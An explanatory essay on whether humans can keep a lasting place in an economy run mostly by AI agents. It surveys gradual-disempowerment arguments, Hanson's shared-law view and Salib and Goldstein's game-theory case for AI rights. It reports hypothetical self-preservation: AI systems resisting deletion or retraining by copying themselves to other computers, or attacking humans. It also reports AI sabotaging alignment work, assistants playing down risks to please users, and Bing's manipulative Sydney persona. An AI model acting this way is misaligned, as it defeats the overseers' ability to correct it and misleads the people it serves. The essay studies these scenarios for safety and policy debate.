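# Can humans keep a stable place in a world run mostly by AI agents?

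## The question and the terms it needs

The question is whether people could have a lasting place in an economy and society where AI systems do most of the work, trading and decision-making, and if so, what would keep them there. It spans economics, political theory and AI safety.

The question assumes that AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and that no single AI has seized power by force. The second assumption sets aside the best-known disaster story about AI, the sudden takeover. People may still lose their place gradually, without any attack, because every firm, ministry and household finds it cheaper to hand the next task to a machine.

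*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asks what roles humans could play after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". People who work on the question disagree about whether any positive equilibrium is stable.

### AI agents, and how close they are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can trade, hire, write and take other actions with little supervision. One clear example is a system that, when told to organise a conference, books the hall, negotiates with caterers, pays the deposits and hires a second agent to build the website. A chatbot that looks up a train time barely meets the definition.

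METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress towards such agents by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes on half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

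The doubling time is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the human testers needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become 12 or 62 hours. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

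The gap is larger in work that a computer cannot mark. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So the first assumption is not yet true. But if the METR trend holds, the horizon on checkable tasks will double three more times in less than a year, passing five weeks of full-time work. That seems near enough to justify arguing about the consequences now.

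Agents also work in very large teams. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. The work took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

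### Why many agents make an ecology

Those 10,000 agents worked for one company on one problem, so they were more like an ant colony than an ecology. An ecology of AI agents is a population of agents that compete for computing power, money and attention, so that some kinds spread and others die out.

The word is more than a figure of speech, because AI systems already meet the usual conditions for natural selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) sets out these conditions. Companies copy a system when they start another instance of a model or train a new model on an old one's outputs. Training supplies variation, since each new version behaves a little differently from the last. Computing power is scarce, so more of one kind of system leaves less room for another. Selection can happen without any agent wanting to reproduce. Suppose two bookkeeping agents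 do equally good accounts, but one also makes its customers slightly nervous about cancelling. In a year there will be more copies of that agent, even though nobody decided that bookkeeping agents should make people nervous.

The lineage is the unit that spreads or dies out. It consists of AI systems that share weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) or a training recipe and pass their behaviour on to successors. A lineage can last for years, even though a single agent in it may run for only ten minutes.

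One weakness of the comparison with nature is that people still do most of the selecting. Companies choose what to train and customers choose what to pay for, and Lo and Zhao grant that humans keep considerable influence over which systems get funded and copied. For now, that looks more like dog breeding than natural selection. Much of the disagreement about the future, including whether selection will favour systems that benefit people, is about how long people will keep doing most of the selecting.

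### The roles that humans might hold

"A place for humans" can mean at least six different things, and writers on the subject often defend one while their critics attack another.

- A worker has labour that someone will pay for. This includes jobs where being human is part of the product, such as priest or poet.
- An owner holds land, shares or computing hardware and lives on the income, whoever does the work.
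- A buyer steers production by spending. The money has to come from somewhere, so this role always leans on one of the others.
- A ruler decides and AI agents carry out the decision. The role covers a citizen with one vote as well as a minister or a judge.
- A protected dependant lives on what others provide and has little say over the terms, as small children do.
- Part of a merged system describes someone who has joined with AI, through implants or through working so closely with it that nobody could tell which of the two made a decision.

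Most adults hold several of these roles at once, and losing paid work need not mean losing the others. A retired teacher who owns a flat, buys groceries and votes still has a place in society. But most people of working age pay for their housing and groceries with wages, and it is not obvious what would replace that income.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who gave the workshop's keynote, separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children at night, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. One person often combines all three, since people mostly work for their own good and that of their families, so it is easy to assume that the three must go together.

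Carlsmith expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive in almost every occupation once technology has gone as far as it can. He largely dismisses the reply that everyone will still want human priests and poets, which assumes that humans will still have the money to pay for them. But human values could continue to direct the work after humans stop doing it. He describes a world in which each person has an AI assistant, as ruthless and capable as any rival, that earns resources for that person to spend on whatever they care about.

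Carlsmith calls this a strange picture with a great many problems, and it depends on three demanding conditions. The assistant has to do what its owner wants. The owner's claim on the earnings has to hold up against much stronger parties. And caring about anything besides growth must not be too great a disadvantage in competition with agents that care only about growth. He worries most about this last condition.

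Under his distinction, the six roles differ in what they supply. The worker supplies labour, and owners, buyers and rulers supply the values that direct it. The protected dependant supplies neither and is only valued, like the sleeping children, so dependants are safe for exactly as long as somebody with power values them. In a merged system the distinction starts to blur, because the person and the machine share the labour and perhaps the values.

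### What "stable" means

An arrangement is stable if it returns to its course after a shock and no participant who could break it would gain by doing so.

Driving on the right is stable because a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. If roadworks push everyone onto the left for a day, traffic returns to the right when the work ends. Ten fishing boats that share a lake might also agree on a catch limit, but each captain earns more by cheating as long as the others comply, so the boats pay an inspector. Suppose cheating brings in an extra 100, the inspector catches one cheat in four, and the fine is 500. A captain who cheats expects to pay 125 to gain 100, so the limit holds. In general, it holds while *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *g* the gain. If the boats then get quieter engines and the inspector catches only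 one cheat in ten, the expected fine drops to 50. Cheating becomes profitable and the agreement collapses, even though its terms haven't changed.

AI agents are likely to change *p* and *g* constantly. A tax, a property right or a ban may work today only because nobody can yet get round it, and a more capable agent can do so without any change in the law. So it matters a lot whether an argument for coexistence holds at one level of AI capability or at all of them.

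This definition counts only participants who can break the arrangement, so a well-run prison can be stable. It also doesn't specify a period. Carlsmith is concerned with the very long term and leaves the next hundred years aside, while a finance minister might be satisfied with thirty years. An arrangement that protects people for two generations and then fails is not stable in the full sense, but it would still be very valuable to the people it protected.

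### Survival, influence and flourishing

A stable arrangement can be bad, so any claim of success needs a standard. The literature uses three. Survival means people continue to exist in lasting numbers. Influence means what people want still changes what happens. Flourishing means their lives go well, on some reasonable account of a good life.

Humans could have survival, flourishing or influence without having all three. A well-kept racehorse has a comfortable life but no say in how the stable is run. A country at war may have a great deal of influence over its own future and very little flourishing. Lo and Zhao's model tracks the size of the human population, so it is a model of survival. Even by that undemanding standard, humanity dwindles in some of the model's cases while AI systems continue to do people some good. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy,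 culture and states through step-by-step replacement, without a takeover. It is first a loss of influence, but some who fear it expect flourishing and survival to fail as well.

Reasonable people disagree about how much it matters for people to have influence if they are flourishing without it, and this is partly a question of values. The practical case for influence is strong, because someone who is well looked after but has no influence cannot do anything if the care gets worse.

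### Systemic coexistence and designed protection

The road and the lake also illustrate the two main kinds of answer. Drivers can keep to the right without caring about each other. Systemic coexistence is the hope that humans will keep their place in a similar way, because the ordinary working of markets, law or selection makes keeping them worthwhile. The catch limit, by contrast, lasts only while someone pays for the inspector. Designed protection is a rule, right, fund or institution built to secure human interests even when the system has no other reason to serve them.

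A rough way to tell systemic coexistence from designed protection is to imagine that nobody with power cares about people as such. Believers in systemic coexistence expect humans to keep their place even then, so they have to explain what humans would still offer that the system could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Those who believe in designed protection expect humans to lose their place unless somebody has already built a defence, and they have to explain who will maintain it once the people it protects have become weak. Some institutions fall between the two. Humans wrote property law for their own purposes, but AI agents that trade with one another may need it just as much. It could then protect human owners because other parties also have reasons to keep it.

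Both families have a long history. According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after emigrating to New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, traced the descent of machines from the lever, the wedge and the pulley, as Darwin had traced the descent of animals. Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. This is the idea of systemic coexistence, and the comparison with animals shows its weakness. Dependence explains why people keep so many cattle, but it does much less to explain kindness. It also protects nobody once it ends, as happened with working horses when engines arrived. Butler does not seem to have trusted it either, since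 he closed the letter with a call for war to the death against the machines.

In 1991 Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin discussed the same dependence in an essay on artificial life, meaning programs that copy themselves and evolve. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, early programs needed humans to reproduce, in a kind of symbiosis, but could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves and evolve beyond human control. Farmer and Belin therefore wanted people to start shaping that evolution early.

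## The view that humans lose their place by default

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people face a substantial risk of being displaced, as working horses were, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and treats this as the default outcome unless a faster disaster happens first.

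### The six claims

AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
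3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may chase the reward more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

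The argument rests mainly on the influence that people have without trying. Even a dictator who cares only about palaces and tanks needs welders who can read a drawing, soldiers fit enough to march and farmers to feed both, so he ends up paying for schools and clinics. Kulveit and colleagues think much of what looks like good government has this origin. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to fund education and extend political rights, while rulers who live on oil money have less need to answer to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people overlook this influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

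The premise is easy to overstate. Many regimes have treated people terribly while depending on them completely, as Mowshowitz points out. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, put it more carefully in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On that reading, being needed limits how badly people fare. It leaves open how much of the difference between North Korea and Norway comes from people being needed, and how much from people who fought for their rights or rulers who cared. If those other causes explain more of the difference, people lose less when they are no longer needed.

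### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of total income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. So most of the spending that guides what firms produce comes from households that earned the money by working. If AI does the work, households lose those wages and the influence over production that came from spending them.

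Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace human workers even if their managers would rather not. A firm that waits for a human to approve each decision will lose customers to one that doesn't. Firms can also copy a good AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a good human worker takes years to train and comes with a minimum wage, safety rules and social security contributions. Expecting to be replaced can also speed up the replacement. A student who expects machines to read X-rays in ten years won't spend those years becoming a radiologist, so the hospital runs short of radiologists and buys the machine sooner. Duvenaud adds that once machines operate more safely than human surgeons, letting a human operate will seem about as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

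On this view, the loss could be mild or severe. In the mild case, people get richer and GDP figures stay strong, but people's share of the economy shrinks and most activity comes to serve purposes that have little to do with them. In the severe case, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food or housing becomes unaffordable even though the economy is producing more than ever.

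The argument has a gap, because if AI systems do all the work, the profits should go to their owners, who are human. The paper says only that a great deal of power may pass to AI systems and that some may effectively own themselves. Mowshowitz fills the gap with a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act without any real control by an owner because owners who insist on control will lose to owners who don't. Much of the later dispute is about whether he is right.

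### Culture

Ideas, customs and beliefs spread from person to person, some better than others, and until now they have all needed human hosts. So a custom that helped its community often spread with it, and one that ruined its community tended to disappear too. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a now-extinct Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex.

Culture can now spread through AI systems as well as through people. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues present Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce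 it easily. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress Sydney, which suggests that people can still suppress unwanted patterns in machine culture when they notice them spreading.

The worry is that people won't notice they are losing their place, or won't want to notice. An AI companion can be endlessly patient, and many people will prefer it to the alternatives. AI can also test variants of a slogan or a video far faster than a society can learn to distrust them. And if machines can spread an ideology that is very bad for humans, it would no longer die out by harming the people who spread it.

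### The state

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could replace them in all three roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want this because rival states will be doing it, software costs less than a civil service, and an obedient system doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

Replacing human staff with AI removes the staff's ability to refuse orders. Police officers sometimes decline to shoot into a crowd because they have relatives in it. A plotter who announces a coup on the radio today still has to persuade the army, and Duvenaud notes that anyone who knows a few soldiers can call them and ask whether it's true. If the army were automated, control of it would depend on who holds the administrator's password.

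Citizens without jobs might also become harder to govern. Duvenaud thinks that if everybody lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to each person, groups will be able to get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger payment. Many people will have time to do this all day. A government would then need its citizens less and have more reason to keep them from political power.

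### How one remedy undoes another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on the three systems to correct each other, because a fix often moves the burden onto the institution that supplies it. Their main example is redistribution, in which the state tries to fix a problem caused by the market, and an imaginary country can illustrate it.

Suppose a country automates most of its office work in ten years. Wages fall, and income tax revenue falls with them. The government responds sensibly by taxing the AI companies and paying every adult a monthly income. Nobody goes hungry, and the economic problem looks solved.

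But the government now pays households instead of relying on their taxes, so a general strike no longer hurts the treasury. Its revenue comes from perhaps five companies. When those companies ask for lower taxes and lighter rules, and mention that a neighbouring country offers both, the finance minister has to listen. Voters could push back, but they get most of their news through assistants that the same companies run. Voters therefore demand regulation of the assistants, which gives officials a say over what voters hear at a time when officials have less reason to care what voters think. A few years later, the monthly payment starts to fall behind rents. People plan a march, and police use software to identify the organisers before they have agreed on a date.

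Every step seems reasonable to the people taking it, and no AI system disobeys anyone. The election is the weakest step in the argument. A monthly payment to every adult would be about as popular as a policy can get, and a party that let it shrink ought to lose. The argument works only if votes stop mattering or voters change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that either will happen, but they do show that institutions can spread harm to one another as easily as help. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes.

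### Why aligned AI might not prevent it

Most technical work on AI safety tries to make each system do what its developers or users intend. Even if that succeeds, some problems will remain, and Duvenaud gives clickbait as an example. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it, and the people who make it know it's bad, but a creator who switches to something more worthwhile loses the audience. If every creator had a perfectly loyal AI, each AI would help its owner make better clickbait. The problem comes from what the market rewards, and no individual AI has the job of fixing that.

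A company's AI purchasing agent or a ministry's planning system can likewise serve its institution faithfully while the institutions together drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on aligning a whole civilisation of people and machines, though they admit that no one yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

They think the loss could be permanent because it removes the means of reversing it. People have recovered from bad governments and economic systems by striking, voting, rebelling or refusing to cooperate. Except for voting, these methods work mainly because somebody needs people's cooperation, and even a vote needs officials and police who will carry out the result.

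The argument for extinction starts from the large amounts of land, energy and food needed to keep billions of humans alive. Duvenaud expects a long and rather pleasant period first, in which people enjoy luxury flats while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when growth reaches a limit, perhaps on land or power, and somebody notices that the acre supporting one family could run millions of digital minds. He points out that property taxes already push elderly people out of large houses to make room for others.

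Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so AI systems would give up almost nothing by leaving it to humans. Duvenaud replied by asking who would sign the deal. A unified government can set aside a forest for monkeys, but if a city grows one house at a time, whoever lives beside the last trees has a good reason to cut them down. So extinction requires both human weakness and a world in which nobody can make a binding promise on behalf of everyone else. Duvenaud expects the ability to coordinate to improve. He describes a race between that improvement and the decline of human influence, and doesn't claim to know which will win.

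### The objection that some people would stay powerful

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is a long set of self-described rough notes by a researcher who also works on AI-assisted coups. Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear and that governments will then have less reason to look after their citizens, but he denies that humans as a whole lose control. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it at over 50%.

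Davidson is just as doubtful about the state. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power to a process that nobody directs, since there are only a few dozen such people and they have strong reasons to stop it. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

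Davidson rejects the premise that losing wages, and later day-to-day decisions, means losing control. Mowshowitz says that an owner who wants to compete must set the AI free. Davidson answers that he could let his AI systems earn as much as possible with no oversight and still own the proceeds. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be very good, and compares future human decision-makers to ten-year-olds in charge of big choices.

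This is a strong reply as long as humans keep what they own. Duvenaud doubts that they will, because the owners would be a small group who produce nothing and don't understand the economy they nominally run, like a king whose ministers do the governing. The comparison is imperfect, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually. But he concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. Davidson's point about AI wages is weaker, because competition also pushes down companies' profits, yet some companies still earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and become enormous.

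Davidson, though, finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most humans might lose power while a few owners and officials keep theirs. He therefore concedes a great deal on whether people in general can keep a place.

### The objection that there is time to respond

Davidson also argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process is easier to correct after it starts. A coup or an AI takeover may be impossible to stop by the time anyone can see it, so people have to prepare in advance. Gradual disempowerment would happen in public, and once it had begun, people would understand it far better and have powerful AI to help them respond.

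One objection is that people will notice their loss of influence while they can still reverse it. One answer is that the early stages would look like prosperity, and a falling share of influence is easy to ignore when incomes are rising and services are improving. Another is that the process may not be very slow, even if it is gradual. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

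Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's hold on the state, followed by a fast seizure of power, such as a coup, once much of the military is automated. If he is right, waiting looks even riskier, because people can act during the slow phase but would not be alarmed into acting until the seizure itself.

Davidson's best argument may be a further one about time. The drift requires slightly misaligned AI, loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to look after its owners' real interests, and he doubts that such a state could last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment while the drift was under way. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, each generation would help build a better one, and the problem would shrink. Systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would bring back the older worry about AI that seeks power. He also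 allows for a third case, in which the systems do whatever earns them approval and people never fully fix the problem. Kulveit and colleagues would reject his premise, since they think AI that follows its instructions well can still produce the drift.

### The objection that AI advisers would warn people

People with aligned AI can ask it what is going to happen to them. An adviser smarter than any human could tell a voter which law will reduce her influence in twenty years, or tell a president that the current race will end with nobody in charge. The critics therefore deny that people's deliberate influence must shrink as they become less useful. With good enough advice, it might even grow. Davidson relies heavily on this argument because his small group of leaders would all have truthful advisers and would deal with each other repeatedly. Cooperation is easier to sustain in repeated dealings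 than in a single encounter, because people can punish cheating the next time.

Duvenaud calls such advisers "the biggest reason for hope", then gives two reasons why they may fail. First, people can see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate against it. Many saw the First World War coming, he says, and some of their efforts to prevent it made things worse. Second, governments may not allow citizens to have fully loyal AI. Everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't help build a bomb, but a government may also not let one organise an effective protest against it. Duvenaud can imagine officials having AI that does whatever they say while everyone else gets a restricted civilian version.

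Davidson gives another reason while trying to build the best case for the other side. He imagines around twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. Customers find warnings about the long-term future unpleasant and the people who issue them annoying. Most switch to assistants that play down the risk but seem trustworthy because they are accurate about anything users can check. The few who still want the truth stay rich for a while, but they dislike the new industries and start fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks.

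He wrote that he found this case more convincing than he had expected, and it seems more plausible than a version in which nobody gets a warning. Leaders already ignore good advisers. Advice removes ignorance as a cause, but it does little about people who would rather not know, or who know about the problem and expect to die before it matters.

Mowshowitz is the most pessimistic writer discussed here, but he thinks that asking an aligned, smarter-than-human AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work". This would require that nobody had already taken an irreversible step, such as making the most capable systems generally available.

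### Where the argument stands in 2026

The two sides have moved closer together. Duvenaud concedes more in his January interview than in the paper. He describes the loss of property as one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and the sudden seizure of power he now thinks most likely is close to what Davidson fears. On the other side, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought told Zershaaneh Qureshi, in an interview recorded in December 2025, that extreme concentration of power could result from gradual changes as well as from a deliberate grab. The two sides now disagree mostly about whether a few humans would still be in charge at the end.

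Newer papers examine the mechanism. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument to skills. It argues that institutions delegate more to AI because humans are slower, that human abilities then decline from disuse, and that each round of delegation makes resistance harder. This strengthens the case against waiting, because a ministry can't take back work that its staff no longer know how to do.

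*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is worth questioning because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and political stability, which a society with failing institutions may not be able to keep supplying.

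## The view that trade, law and competition can sustain coexistence

Duvenaud concedes that he can't rule out humans collecting a small rent forever. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers hope that something like this rent, along with AI agents' own need for property law and reliable partners, will let humans keep a stable place.

### Retiring among machines

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) says he thinks a law that both robots and people accept matters more than whether robots are weak or have the right values. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak and low in status, while experts at a workshop mostly wanted robots with the right values. Hanson compares the arrival of advanced AI with moving abroad. People who had to leave their country would want a place that paid for their skills, sold what they liked cheaply and kept thieves in check.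 They wouldn't look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid inhabitants, and few would consult a survey of the locals' values.

Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson changes the comparison to retirement. A British pensioner in Portugal may have nothing to sell to the Portuguese, but she needs her bank to honour her account, the courts to recognise that she owns her flat and the police to keep burglars out of it. She can be content without knowing what her neighbours believe. Humans could likewise own a small share of an enormous economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and they kept 1% of it, their share would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. Hanson thinks such an income should buy "a comfortable if not central place". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a related future in which emulations, computer copies of human minds, do nearly all the work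 and ordinary people live off their investments.

Hanson states openly that all this depends on robots keeping the peace with humans through the same law that they use among themselves. The case for expecting this is that robots need that law too. Suppose that ten thousand agents and a million humans own shares in a power company, and some of the agents propose to cancel the human shares. An agent that has lent money against those shares would lose its security. An older agent that newer ones already outperform would have reason to worry that its own shares will be next. Both may vote against the proposal to protect themselves, even if they don't care about humans at all.

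Hanson concludes that people shouldn't much care what law-abiding robots want. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is surely right, and it makes the shared law Hanson relies on a second-best option, worth having if nobody can build such an AI or be sure of having built one. A commenter on Hanson's post raised a harder problem. He wrote that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the powerful from cheating, so a shared law must also prevent power from becoming centralised. Hanson proposes no mechanism for that in the post.

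### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how humans and AI systems with conflicting goals could reach the outcome Hanson would like without fighting first. Their argument doesn't require AI to be aligned. They consider systems that can reason strategically and have moderate power, so a revolt might succeed or fail.

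Under present law an AI system is its developer's property. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system can't pursue its goals once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to someone else's computers. The police and the government would then side with the owner, which gives the system a reason to treat humanity as a whole as its opponent. The company gets the benefit of switching the system off, while everyone else bears most of the risk of retaliation.

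Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, "humans" and "AI", who each choose once whether to attack. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell below shows the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
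|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker, 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

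Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, striking first is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. The assumption that striking first is better seems the easiest to doubt, since nobody knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage in a conflict with AI. Salib and Goldstein grant that other games might fit the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

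Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing further to lose. A right not to be deleted could help more, but only within a narrow range. Suppose the right shifts an amount *t* from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys. The AI will obey only if *t* is more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans will keep exploiting it only if 5,000 − *t* is more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. Any *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore keeps the peace. But if exploiting an obedient AI brings humans 3,999 instead of 5,000 before the transfer, *t* has to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible.

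Even where such a right works, it has the odd consequence that the AI would do best by attacking humans if they became kinder and stopped exploiting it. The right is also hard to believe in, because every improvement in the AI's position leaves humans worse off, and they can take it back later.

### How trade changes the game

To keep humans and AIs from fighting, Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts, in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. A contract in which both sides promise not to fight would be worthless, because no court could enforce it against the winner.

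In the simplest example, a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6 and the price is 3. Each side ends up with 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. If no court will enforce the deal, whoever cheats an honest partner gets 5, so neither side trades. When a court makes the cheat pay damages, the gain from cheating falls to 2 and both sides keep their word.

In the model, a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 but can happen only once, while a trade gains each side 3 and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Two players who expect trade to continue that long do better by keeping the peace, and their promises become believable because both benefit from keeping them.

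The AI needs two further rights for this to work. It must be able to own property, or someone could confiscate its earnings. It must also be able to sue people who damage it, or a human could back any offer with a threat. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AI systems should vote. They would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private, because each could let an AI become much stronger without people knowing.

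An AI that owns property also has something to lose. Governments could fine it, bar it from certain kinds of business or require it to report how it uses its computing power. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalties on how much an offence helps an AI escape control, even if the offence hasn't harmed anyone yet.

Salib and Goldstein's calculation of the gains from repeated trade leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing a later gain less than an earlier one. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace becomes the better choice, but this holds only if the discounting is mild. If each gain counts for a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *r* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, peace is the better choice as long as both sides discount gains by less than about 20% a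 year. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger trades would relax these limits, but an impatient agent might still prefer to attack however long trade could go on.

An agent might also expect trade to end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would want to attack before the previous trade, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore requires that trade have no known end. They rely on human work keeping some value through comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything still gains by trading what it is least bad at, but they accept that human work might not keep that value.

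Giving AI systems rights does not make peace the only stable outcome. If either side expects an attack, it still does best to attack first, so each needs a reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to demand them. Humans could take everything a weak system produces, so sharing the proceeds would be a costly and therefore believable sign that they mean to cooperate.

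There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review cited by Salib and Goldstein found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In these cases, though, neither side was hopelessly outmatched and both had something to sell, so the evidence applies more to the early years of dealing with AI agents than to the later ones.

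Salib and Goldstein's proposal also weakens Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues, which relied on AI systems earning little or paying heavy taxes. Under the proposal, AI systems would own what they earn, so some of the wealth that Davidson expected humans to hold would go to AI systems instead. A tax heavy enough to make those earnings trivial would remove the systems' reason to keep the peace.

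### The laws against AI personhood

American legislators are mostly moving in the opposite direction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed bills declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and every type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its legal code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March, but the bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

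Ohio's House Bill 469 would block almost every part of Salib and Goldstein's scheme. It would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business, bearing liability and marrying (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in the spring of 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* record.

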